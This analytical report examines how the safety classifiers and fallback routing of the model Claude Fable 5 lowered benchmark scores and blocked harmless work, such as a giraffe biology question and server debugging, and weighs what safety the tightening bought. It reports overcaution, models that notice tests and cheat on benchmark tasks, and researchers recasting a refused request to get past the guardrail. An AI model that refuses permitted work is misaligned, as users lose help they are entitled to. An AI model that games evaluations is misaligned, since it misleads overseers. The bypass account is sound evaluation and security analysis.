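Testers can narrow down how much a guardrail lowers a model's score. No model can score above 100%, so if the blended score is 93%, the guardrail can't have lowered it by more than 7 points. Testers can also check how other models do on the flagged tasks. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, after the model's return in July, using MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Fable 5 missed 258 questions, mostly by refusing them, and three other models all got 215 of those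 right. Fable 5 would presumably have got most of those 215 right without the guardrail. But one of the three models was Opus 4.8, Fable 5's usual fallback, so a user with the fallback turned on would have lost very little on these questions.

This works well for easy questions. But if every available model fails a flagged task, outsiders can't tell whether the strong model would have solved it, and a stronger model is most useful on such tasks.

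### The Terminal-Bench calculation

Anthropic published the figures needed for a full calculation on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% without the safeguards, Fable 5 scored 84.3% with them, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on its own. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, the classifiers fired and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task.

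The guardrails therefore cost 3.7 points. Since the loss is f(m − b),

m − b = 3.7 / 0.209 ≈ 18 points.

The unguarded model would therefore have beaten the fallback by about 18 points on the flagged trials. Its lead over Opus 4.8 on the whole benchmark was only 5.3 points. If the lead had been the same on the flagged trials, the guardrails would have lowered Fable 5's score by 1.1 points, to about 86.9%.

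Anthropic ran each task five times with Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, for 445 trials each. Fable 5 probably had the same number, since 20.9% of 445 is almost exactly 93. If so, a loss of 3.7 points is about 16 extra failures, and under the formula, all of them fall in those 93 trials. If the gap were even across all trials, those 93 would have produced about five extra failures.

One possible reason is that the classifiers flagged tasks on which the new model had an unusually large lead. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8 at building attacks, so the gap might well be bigger on tasks that resemble security work than on ordinary programming.

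The switch itself may also affect the score. Opus 4.8 took over a half-finished job, with files and a plan from another model. It might misunderstand the plan or repeat work, or it might benefit if Fable 5 had already done the hard part. So b on this benchmark is the success rate on tasks that Fable 5 started and Opus 4.8 took over, which could differ a lot from what Opus 4.8 would have scored on the same tasks from the start. Anthropic could measure the effect of the handover by also running Opus 4.8 from the start on the tasks that Fable 5's classifiers flagged and comparing the results.

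Results from ProgramBench, which has a model rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation, hint that the handover matters. Every task is of a kind that Fable 5's classifiers block, so Anthropic gave no separate score for Fable 5. Mythos 5 passed 84% to 93% of the hidden tests, depending on how many working sessions it had, and Opus 4.8 passed 79% to 88%. Opus 4.8 was only about 5 points behind when it did the whole job itself. But ProgramBench has different tasks and a different way of scoring, so the comparison can't settle whether the handover matters.

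The third reason is noise. If we treat each trial as an independent toss of a weighted coin, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 2.3 points. The 95% range for the loss then runs from slightly below zero to about 8 points, which would put the gap on flagged trials between zero and nearly 40 points. Using the same 89 tasks for both models makes the real noise somewhat smaller, but differences between testers' computers can add to it. The benchmark's maintainers got 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Anthropic got 83% with the same settings.

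So a true loss of about 1 point could have shown up as 3.7 by chance, and the 18-point figure is too uncertain to support any theory about why the gap was so large. It also may not hold on other benchmarks. Fable 5 was half a point or less behind Mythos 5 on the two SWE-bench tests of repairing real software for which Anthropic gave both scores. The two models tied at 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using a desktop computer.

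Both scores also have to come from the same tester. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a score of 80.52% for the model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, also with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. That is almost 4 points below Anthropic's figure for the same product. Someone who subtracted it from Anthropic's score for Mythos 5 would conclude that the guardrails lower the score by 7.5 points, when half of that gap comes from differences in how the two companies ran the test.

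### What testers found in June

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an overview in The Batch newsletter, describes how testers handled the refusals in the few days before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

Vals AI, which ranks models on tasks of economic value, found that Fable 5's API often refused requests, especially on biology and security. It therefore ran its tests with Opus 4.8 as a fallback, then also published scores that counted each refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 ranked second with the fallback, scoring 93.18%, and 94th without it, scoring 55.56%.

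We can estimate from these two scores how often the filter was triggered. Their difference, fb, is 37.6 points, and b can't exceed 100%, so f must be at least 37.6%. Since a can't exceed 100% either, at least 55.56% of the questions got through, so f is at most 44.4%. Fable 5 must have refused between about 75 and 88 of the 198 questions.

That is a very high rate for a science exam, but the drop of almost 38 points greatly exaggerates what most users lost. With the fallback on, the loss was at most about 7 points. Anthropic's score for Mythos 5 on the same questions was 94.1%, which suggests the loss was closer to 1 point, though the two companies' results aren't strictly comparable. The 55.56% figure is accurate for developers who had not set up a fallback.

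Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the overall Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The filter evidently affected few tasks in the index, or at least few that Opus 4.8 could solve, since a flagged task that the fallback also fails counts as a failure in both scores. Someone whose work resembles the index's tasks could have rightly concluded that the guardrails barely reduced performance, but a biology teacher who looked at GPQA could have rightly concluded that the model was unusable for their work.

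Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 for Anthropic before the launch and published only the blended score. The model ranked first on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, with a score of 64.9. It fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, it scored 53% and fell back on 9% of questions.

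We can estimate the loss on that exam from Anthropic's figures. Without tools such as web search, Mythos 5 scored 9.2 points higher on it than Opus 4.8. If the gap was the same on flagged questions, the fallback lowered the score by 9% of 9.2 points, or about 0.8 points. If the gap was three times as large, as the Terminal-Bench results might suggest, the loss was about 2.5 points. Fable 5 was more than 7 points ahead of every other model in Artificial Analysis's results, so either loss would be well below its lead.

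*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) measures longer work with 1,490 tasks based on projects that professionals had already completed. One example of a suitable task is putting a running cheetah from one video into another. The model works on a virtual computer, and a program compares its output with an expert's version or a list of requirements.

According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testers reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of these tasks. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, with a combined pass rate of 22.0%. These figures don't fit together. If 35% of the tasks had gone to the fallback, the combined rate would have been

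0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% ≈ 21.0%.

To get 22.0%, the share has to be about 15%, or between 13% and 17% allowing for rounding. The 35% may come from a different set of tasks or count something other than completed diversions. The 15% figure is better for calculating the loss because it follows from the pass rates.

GPT-5.5's results give some idea of how hard the diverted tasks were. It passed 24.0% of all the tasks and, if the overview's other figure refers to the same subset, 23.8% of those that Fable 5 completed alone. The diverted tasks were therefore no harder for GPT-5.5 than the rest. If the same was true of Fable 5, it would have passed about 22.8% of them without guardrails, and the diversions lowered its overall score by 0.8 points. That is a small loss, but the two models' scores were only 2 points apart.

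The switches were also easy to overlook because Claude Code, the Anthropic programming tool the testers used, recorded each change of model in a separate log entry and not in the answer. A tester who didn't search the logs would have attributed Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5.

A much smaller test measured only how often the filter blocked a question. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which nobody appears to have reviewed, tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 through Claude Code on 120 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. The questions were the first 15 from each of eight of the exam's 57 subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all of them, while Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43.

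| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall rate of 36% means little because it depends on which subjects the test included. It would have been 0% on mathematics alone and 100% on school biology alone. The rates for individual subjects are more informative, but 15 questions is a small sample. A result of 8 out of 15 is consistent with a true rate between about 30% and 75%. Even so, 15 out of 15 makes it very likely that the filter was blocking most school biology, which fits Anthropic's later admission that it had diverted almost all biology questions.

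The computer security row is surprising because Fable 5's rules restrict so much security work. The cyber classifiers probably screened for practical work on code, and multiple-choice questions about the theory of encryption or passwords don't involve any. A test made of exam questions would therefore miss most of the performance loss for programmers, just as Terminal-Bench would miss most of the loss for biology teachers.

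These tests also show why a single figure for how often Fable 5 falls back is of little use. Anthropic's figure was under 5% of sessions, Artificial Analysis found about 8% of tasks, and the rate on Terminal-Bench was 20.9% of trials. All three can be correct because f depends on the work as much as on the classifier. One reviewer, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities*, wanted a "hit safeguard %" beside each benchmark score. This would be easy to provide. With f, the blended score and either of the other two, a reader can calculate both a and b.

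By September, Vals AI had moved toward reporting how fallbacks affect scores. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the newer model scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, or 79.03% if the 23 of 267 tasks that involved a fallback count as failures. The difference is 16 tasks, so the fallback models must have completed 16 of the 23.

### Why ARC Prize declined to test

The ARC Prize Foundation runs the ARC-AGI tests, abstract puzzles meant to be unlike anything in a model's training data, and keeps some of the puzzles private. Under Fable 5's terms, Anthropic would keep all prompts and answers for 30 days, so the foundation declined to run its verified tests on the model. It said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

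A benchmark loses much of its value once its questions leak, because a developer can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model can then score well without reasoning any better. Sun and colleagues publish only 150 of their 1,490 tasks for the same reason. Anthropic might have kept the puzzles safe, but the foundation and everyone who relied on later scores would have had to take its word for it.

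Keeping records is also a safeguard, since it helps a company find misuse that its filters missed. Here it had a drawback that none of the formulas above include. Puzzles about coloured grids have nothing to do with viruses or hacking, so they would probably have set off the classifiers very rarely and could have given outsiders a nearly clean measure of the strong model.

### Benchmarks for needless refusals

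Other research measures only how often a model refuses harmless requests, known as *over-refusal*, and not the quality of its answers. The best-known test for it is XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024. Its harmless prompts contain alarming words, such as a request to "kill" a frozen program, according to *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026). A filter that relies on such words will block these prompts.

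XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses the safe ones only and reports the share that a model refuses, with another AI system deciding what counts as a refusal. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) instead combines both kinds of mistake into one "wrong rate":

250/450 × (share of safe prompts refused) + 200/450 × (share of unsafe prompts answered).

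If a model refuses 10% of the safe prompts, fully or partly, and answers 5% of the unsafe ones, it scores 10% by the first method and 7.8% by the second. The combined rate also doesn't show which mistake the model makes. A developer could make the model refuse more safe prompts without changing this rate, as long as the model also answered fewer unsafe ones.

The choice of prompts matters even more than the formula. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several guardrails on two sets of harmless prompts and counted a false refusal whenever either the filter or the model kept the user from getting an answer. When the guardrail was an added instruction that encouraged the model to refuse, the model refused 39% of the prompts in one set and 86% of those in the other, OR-Bench, whose questions sound riskier. A developer could not tell from either rate how many of its actual customers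 would be affected.

The same caution applies to tests of separate filters. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 of them and found a few that balanced false alarms and misses reasonably well. When judging users' prompts, the best of these wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe prompts and missed 9.58% of unsafe ones. Benchmark prompts are deliberately close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, while most real requests are far from it, so a filter with this score would not necessarily block 9% of ordinary requests, which would be intolerable in a product. This difference is how Anthropic's January system could refuse only 0.05% of real traffic.

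*SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless prompts. Scores on XSTest, an older over-refusal test, had a weak negative correlation with scores on the newer one, so a good score on one did not guarantee a good score on the other. The most frequent false refusals in *SSP-Bench* concerned discrimination and sensitive history or politics, which Fable 5's filter did not cover.

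XSTest would probably not have revealed Fable 5's biggest problem either, because the filter blocked a question about giraffes for its subject, and the question contained no alarming words. Anthropic's system card reports very low over-refusal for the model, but only in the areas the company had tested, such as users' wellbeing and political bias. That result can be accurate even if the product also blocks school biology questions.

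A better way to catch such problems is to run ordinary benchmarks and count the refusals. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) did so on seven benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA Diamond, as well as on XSTest. Some of the defences it compared refused more than a tenth of the harmless questions. This method adds little work because developers already run most of these benchmarks, and the questions cover subjects that nobody would think to include in a refusal test.

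Even this approach can miss the performance loss if the product has a fallback. An automatic judge that reads only the final answer will record no refusal when Opus 4.8 gives a helpful reply. The over-refusal rate could then be zero on a test where the strong model answered nothing. Testers have to record which model replied and then compare the two models' answers, which again involves f, m and b.

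Most over-refusal tests also consist of single questions, while the serious failures often happen in long tasks, where one blocked request can stop the whole job. Refusal rates can also depend on the software that runs the model. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on one biology benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a program called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Claude Opus 5 usually refused more often in Claude Code. A company that wants to know how much the guardrails will reduce performance therefore has to test them on its own tasks and in its own software.

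## How much did Fable 5 lose when its guardrails were tightened?

Fable 5 was much worse at debugging when it came back on 1 July 2026, but it lost little or nothing on the other work that testers scored both before and after. How much it lost on debugging depends heavily on whether the tester credited it with answers from Opus 4.8, its fallback.

### The scores from June and July

The most detailed comparison is Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. Mercor, a company that tests AI models on professional work, ran both versions on two of its benchmarks. APEX-SWE covers software engineering and has two parts. In integration tasks, the model has to build something, such as a connection between two services. In observability tasks, it has to work out why a program is failing from error logs and other records the program leaves as it runs. APEX-Agents, the other benchmark, has longer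 tasks from professional services.

The most dramatic result came from BridgeBench, a coding benchmark on which Fable 5's debugging score reportedly fell from 86.2 to 25.9.

| Test | June | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeBench, debugging | 86.2 | 25.9 | −60.3 |
| APEX-SWE, both parts | about 65.5 | 54.8 | −10.7 |
| APEX-SWE, observability | 69.67 | 50.33 | −19.3 |
| APEX-SWE, integration | 61.33 | 59.33 | −2.0 |
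| APEX-Agents | 43.6 | 43.3 | −0.3 |

Mercor says only that the overall APEX-SWE score fell by roughly 10 points. The overall score for July, 54.8, equals the average of that month's two part scores, so the overall score for June should be the average of the June parts, 65.5. That would make the fall 10.7 points, of which Observability accounts for 9.7.

Fable 5's performance on Arena also reportedly changed little. Arena users compare answers from two models without knowing which is which and vote for the better one. They can ask whatever they like, and most people don't ask chatbots for help debugging a server. Even when the classifier fires, a voter may like Opus 4.8's answer just as well.

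### Most of the BridgeBench fall came from rerouting

Nine of the twelve debugging tasks in TypeScript, a common language for building websites, reportedly went to Opus 4.8 in July, and the testers scored all nine as zero. Suppose Fable 5 did as well as before on the remaining three. The average for the twelve tasks would then be

3/12 × 86.2 ≈ 21.6.

This is even lower than the 25.9 that BridgeBench gave it, so rerouting is enough to explain the whole fall without any change in the model's skill. (The calculation can only be approximate. Nine zeros out of twelve leave a maximum of 25 points, so the official score must include other tasks or give some tasks more weight.)

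App users would have received Opus 4.8's answers to those nine tasks. If Opus 4.8 had averaged, say, 60 on them, the blended score would have been about 67, a loss of roughly 20 points instead of 60.

The test also had only twelve tasks, so each one counts for more than 8 points of the average, and all twelve involve debugging in TypeScript. The result is good evidence that the new classifier often blocked that kind of work, but it doesn't show how often the classifier blocked programmers in general.

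### Diagnosing faults and building things

Mercor's test was larger. Its four APEX-SWE percentages are all consistent with 300 attempts per part, which would mean Fable 5 succeeded on 209 observability attempts in June and 151 in July. If the attempts were independent, the difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 19-point fall is far too large to be chance. The fall would still be hard to explain by chance if the 300 attempts were three runs of the same 100 tasks. The 2-point fall on integration could easily be noise.

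This pattern fits the warning that the July classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but the warning doesn't explain why observability suffered so much more than other coding. One likely reason is that observability tasks require the model to read logs. On a help page about two later models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic explains that its classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a fallback. If Fable 5's classifiers worked the same way, the logs could have triggered them, since logs from a broken server and from a server under attack may both be full of crashes, failed logins and malformed requests. A request to connect a shop's website to its payment service contains much less of this.

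Under Anthropic's own rules, blocking such work is a mistake. In a post published soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic sorted security-related requests into four groups. The classifier is supposed to block two of them, prohibited uses such as writing ransomware and high-risk uses such as penetration testing. It also blocks many low-risk requests as part of the safety margin. Debugging and log analysis are in the fourth group, "benign use", and Anthropic calls any block there a likely false positive. The loss that Mercor measured was therefore almost entirely a side effect of the tighter guardrails.

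It is less clear how rerouting produced a loss of 19 points. Mercor notes that blocked prompts go to Opus 4.8 but doesn't report how many did. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on the whole benchmark, about 20 points below Fable 5 in June. If the gap was the same on observability, and Opus 4.8 took over some of the tasks and did as well as usual, the share it took over must have been

19.3 / 20.2 ≈ 96%.

In other words, the classifier would have had to divert nearly every observability task. This is possible, since a long task gives it many chances to fire, but there are other explanations. Opus 4.8 may be weaker at diagnosing faults than at integration, or may do badly when it inherits a half-finished job. Some blocked tasks may also have counted as failures, in which case a much lower rate would be enough. If all of them did, and they were of average difficulty, the classifier would have needed to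 block only about 28% of the tasks.

The difference matters to a company choosing a model. If the classifier diverts 96% of fault diagnosis, the company is paying for Fable 5 but mostly getting Opus 4.8 for that work. If it blocks 28% and the company's software has no fallback, setting one up would recover much of the loss. A count of fallbacks for each task would have shown which explanation is right.

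The two versions of Fable 5 performed almost identically on professional-services work. Their main APEX-Agents scores were 43.3% and 43.6%, and both met 59.2% of the individual grading criteria. Mercor also reports that Fable 5 solved 243 of 480 tasks in July and 246 in June. Those counts come to about 51%, well above the main scores, so they probably measure something else, perhaps tasks solved in at least one of several tries. The change is well within the margin of error on either measure.

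Even after its losses, Fable 5 was still better at software engineering than Opus 4.8, the model it fell back to, and led it by 9.5 points on APEX-SWE. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported that Fable 5 also came first on that benchmark a week after its return. On the benchmark's main measure, which considers how well a solution is designed as well as whether it works, Fable 5 scored 29.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 25.0%. There is no June score for comparison, so this result can't show how much the new classifier reduced performance, but the classifier clearly hadn't brought Fable 5 down to the level of its fallback on ordinary engineering work.

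### Other things that may have changed

We can attribute the whole difference to the new classifier only if nothing else changed between the two tests. Anthropic announced no change to the model itself, but a model's score also depends on the instructions the software gives it, how long it may work on a task, and what happens after a refusal. Mercor found that Fable 5 used about 6% fewer tokens per run on APEX-Agents in July (1.29 million compared with 1.37 million). That may be ordinary variation, or something other than the classifier may have changed slightly.

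The June version of Fable 5 was also changing from day to day. The day after launch, a writer at Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and triggered a switch to the weaker model. By the time the publication's article *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* came out, the same question got a normal answer. Willison recorded that, in the same week, Anthropic replaced its hidden limits on AI research with visible fallbacks. Someone who tested Fable 5 on 9 June was therefore using a somewhat different product from someone who tested it on 12 June.

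If testers change a benchmark between two runs, the difference between the scores will also partly reflect that change. Ehrenberg's team found signs in 49% of the trials they checked that Fable 5 had noticed it was taking a test, such as looking online for the original solution. In response, they restricted internet access. They also left 12 of the 100 tasks out of the default ranking because a model had cheated on them. This shifted some of the published scores.

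The cleanest way to measure how much the July classifier reduced performance would be to run the old and new classifiers on the same tasks in the same week and record which model answered each time. Anthropic could easily do this, but outside testers could not because the June version was no longer available.

### Less use is a separate loss

Many subscribers also had less access to Fable 5 in July. Under the terms in Anthropic's redeployment post, people on several paid plans could spend up to half of their weekly usage limit on the model until 7 July, and after that they had to buy usage credits. A subscriber who ran out and went back to Opus 4.8 would have got worse results, and might have concluded that Fable 5 had become less capable. But a usage limit doesn't affect the quality of the model's answers or its benchmark scores.

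Later changes in price and plan access help users, but they too are no evidence that the guardrails had become less restrictive. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that when Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 in November, it again included the Fable line in its Pro plan and standard Team seats, for up to half of the weekly limits. The price had fallen from $10 to $8 per million input tokens.

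### The August update for biology

The July classifier affected only computer security. Biology users, who had rarely got Fable 5's own answers since launch, had to wait until 7 August.

On that date, Anthropic announced the retrained biology classifier. Its rules now described harmless uses in detail, and experts inside and outside the company had commented on them. Biology fallbacks reportedly fell by 85%.

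The gain went mainly to patients, students and clinicians. A person who wants to understand a lab result or a pupil revising cell division should now usually get Fable 5's own answer, and doctors and nurses should get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, and Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. So an average reduction of 85% could mean a reduction of nearly 100% for a schoolteacher and close to zero for a virologist. (Anthropic planned to serve researchers through a separate programme for verified users.)

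Each remaining fallback also reduces performance less than it did in June, because the requests now go to Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8. But the requests that still fall back are probably the ones on which Fable 5 has the biggest lead. Sending a question about photosynthesis to a weaker model never did much harm, because any capable model can answer it, but sending a hard question about designing a molecule can do more. The total loss to users has therefore probably fallen by less than 85%.

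Anthropic reported that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research requests, but the announcement doesn't give the rate at which it misses harmful ones. This makes the drop in false positives hard to judge, since accepting more misses would also have reduced them. The detailed new rules are a good reason to think the classifier did improve, but Anthropic's diagram also shows that it now allows more of the requests it used to block as a precaution.

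### Fable 5.1 allowed more security work

Programmers waited until September for a new model, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presented partly as a response to complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. Anthropic had begun to lose business over these complaints. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, in part because of the interruptions.

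The biggest change was to the rules. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, anyone may now ask the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocks the same request for compiled programs, the finished form that runs on a computer. Anthropic reasons that people who have the source code are more often its owners, while people who have only the finished program are more often attackers. Maria, the baker who wanted to find the flaw in her own login page, could now get Fable 5.1 to find it, though the classifier would probably still block the program proving that the flaw is real.

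Anthropic also reduced mistaken blocks on defensive work, such as repairing known flaws and responding to a break-in. To test this, it took a sample of security-related sessions from two older models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, and checked how many each model's classifier would block. Fable 5.1's classifier blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's.

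According to the card, Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did "at launch" in June, before the July classifier made them more common. If that is right, Anthropic had more than reversed the July increase within about two months, at least on average. It did so even though Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than Fable 5, which was the company's reason for giving Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin than Opus 5.

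Axios reported that the change cut security-related interventions per session by roughly 60% for some users. The fallback rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 fell by a similar 59%, from 20.9% of trials in Anthropic's June test of Fable 5 to 8.6% in Vals AI's September test of Fable 5.1. This gives the Axios figure some independent support. The two testers used different software, so the close match is partly luck, but a large drop seems real.

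Axios also mentioned 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. This is almost certainly the August improvement, not a second one, because Anthropic's card states that Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

In an early outside test, reported in *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran Fable 5 three times on each of 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a popular toolkit for building websites. They remarked that "it does security work now", which suggests that programmers noticed the difference. Fable succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs, and so did Opus 5, which has looser guardrails. For work like this, users can't be losing much accuracy to Fable's guardrails if they can get equally good results from another model in the same app.

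The loss on deliberately blocked work did not shrink. On Anthropic's tests of hacking skill, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8, which provides the answers when they fire. Meanwhile, the model behind the classifiers improved. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts to build attacks on Firefox, and Mythos 5.1 in 98.0%, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The gap between what the model can do and what the public gets therefore grew from about 80 to 89 percentage points, as Anthropic intended. A professional penetration tester without special access was no better off in September than in June.

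### Fable 5.2 and the missing rate

The latest change came on 9 November with Fable 5.2. In early testing on the chat site and two of Anthropic's other products, it had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Security blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If there were no other kinds, these figures imply that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned security, because

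0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%.

Blocked security requests still go to Opus 4.8, and blocked biology requests go to Opus 5. Anthropic says the guardrails are as robust as before.

The successive reductions can't reliably be combined into a total, because the company counted biology "fallbacks" in August, interventions "per session" in September and "blocks" in November, and the September figure applied only to some users. If they could be combined, falls of 85% and then 40% in biology would leave 9 fallbacks for every 100 at the launch, and two falls of 60% in security would leave 16 for every 100. The users may also have changed. A security engineer whom Fable 5 kept interrupting in July may have switched to another model by November, which would lower the number of blocks without any improvement in the classifier. The September test on a fixed set of sessions avoids this problem, so it is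 better evidence than the larger percentages.

Users would most like to know how often Fable now falls back. The last published figure, under 5% of sessions, is from Anthropic's June launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Since then the company seems to have published only reductions relative to an earlier version. There is no figure for July, when the rate was probably at its highest, at least for programmers.

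Le Goff points out in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* that even an up-to-date average would be a poor guide for any one person. He mentions an independent evaluation in which Fable 5.2 switched to Opus 4.8 after a request for a plan to harden an application (make it more difficult to attack), though the classifier is supposed to allow that kind of defensive work. He advises anyone comparing models to check the name shown beside the answer, since choosing Fable 5.2 from the menu doesn't guarantee that it will write the answer.

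## How much safety did the tighter guardrails buy?

The July classifier gave programmers worse results on debugging, but Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company added that Fable 5 may still answer in a very small share of cases, though without enough detail to help an attacker.

### One technique, blocked 99% of the time

The figure covers a single technique, which Anthropic had studied and trained the classifier to catch, so a high score is weak evidence about techniques that nobody has tried yet. Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of attempts behind the figure, how much the testers varied the wording, or how often the June classifier had already blocked the same technique. Without the June rate, outsiders can't work out how much the rate changed.

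Even a full set of block rates would not measure safety, because blocking a request helps only if the answer would have led to harm. For one technique, the harm prevented is roughly

N × (p₀ − p₁) × u,

where N is the number of criminals who try it, p₀ and p₁ are the shares who get past the old and new filters, and u is the extra damage each can do with the answer, compared with what he could do using other tools. Suppose 1,000 criminals try the technique, all of them would have got past the June filter, and ten get past the July one. The new filter stops 990 criminals. But if each of them can get the same answer elsewhere, u is zero and the 990 blocks prevent nothing.

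Anthropic has in effect published p₁, which is under 1%, and argued that u is close to zero. If so, the gain from blocking this technique was also close to zero. A stricter filter may also stop other attacks that nobody has reported, and u could be large for those. Most of the safety case for the July classifier depends on such attacks, which are hard to count.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the June and the July safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its post that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The post gives no block rates from these tests and doesn't list the attacks CAISI tried. Because the praise covers both versions, it doesn't help estimate the improvement. It also seems at odds with the June order, because the testers who praised the original safeguards belong to the department that restricted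 Fable 5. They may have reached that view only after 12 June, or senior officials may have cared more about the skills that the safeguards restrict.

### The same answers from weaker models

Anthropic's evidence that u is small comes from its own tests of other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could find the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. Every model Anthropic tried could also produce the one exploit demonstration. It named eight of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model.

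When the July classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's app, the app sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could do the same work. A criminal who repeats Amazon's experiment can therefore use that model to find the same flaws, unless its own safeguards block the request.

Some outside observers agreed that the finding was minor. CyberScoop wrote that the capabilities in Amazon's report were by all accounts not cutting-edge. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* said that even Kimi K2.7, an open model, could find the same holes, though Techzine acknowledged knowing very little about the specifics. Nobody can withdraw an open model, so this part of the comparison will hold whatever Anthropic or OpenAI do with their own models.

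Still, the comparison depends on how hard Amazon's examples are. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read the Amazon report, writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with published vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. If the flaws are easy to find, a weak model and a strong one will both find them, and the comparison can't show which is more capable.

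Officials needed to know whether the same technique would have worked on a flaw that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no skills unique to Mythos, but this describes the results of Amazon's tests, and the post includes no trial on harder code. It also gives no success rates for the models. A model that finds a flaw in one run out of ten and a model that finds it every time both "could" find it, but the second is far more useful to someone searching thousands of programs.

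The uplift argument is convincing for the behaviour in Amazon's report but less convincing for the technique in general. Anthropic could strengthen the argument by publishing results on flaws of varying difficulty.

### Why Moussouris called it defensive work

Fable 5 refused the researchers' direct request. According to Moussouris, they then got their results by asking for ordinary defensive work and taking several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the fixes. She denies that this was a guardrail bypass. In her view, finding a bug, fixing it and testing the fix is the most valuable thing an AI model can do for people who defend computer systems.

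Her account helps explain how the same code could look like an attack to officials and like routine work to her. After Maria repairs the flaw in her bakery's login page, the usual way to test the repair is to run a program that tries to get in through the old hole. If the program succeeded before the repair and fails afterwards, the repair works. The same program is a simple exploit when someone runs it against a website that still has the flaw.

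Moussouris concluded that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse at defence. She was too pessimistic about a fix if the 99% figure is right. Her prediction about defence was largely right for July, when Fable 5 became much worse at diagnosing faults, but later versions recovered some of that ability.

Her independence matters because few outsiders have seen the report, which she got from Anthropic. She told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, the agency she was criticising. But she had a settled view of export controls. She had spent years helping to renegotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on such controls, after a 2013 rule on "intrusion software" accidentally covered the work of people who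 report and repair flaws. She also signed the open letter against the June order. None of this makes her description of the experiment less credible, though someone with a different history might have worried more about what the technique could do on harder code.

Anthropic came close to her position in September, when it let anyone ask Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. Users can now request much of what Amazon's researchers could get in June only by working around a filter. The July tightening therefore added about two months of protection against the model being used to find flaws.

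### Whether a small bypass points to a larger one

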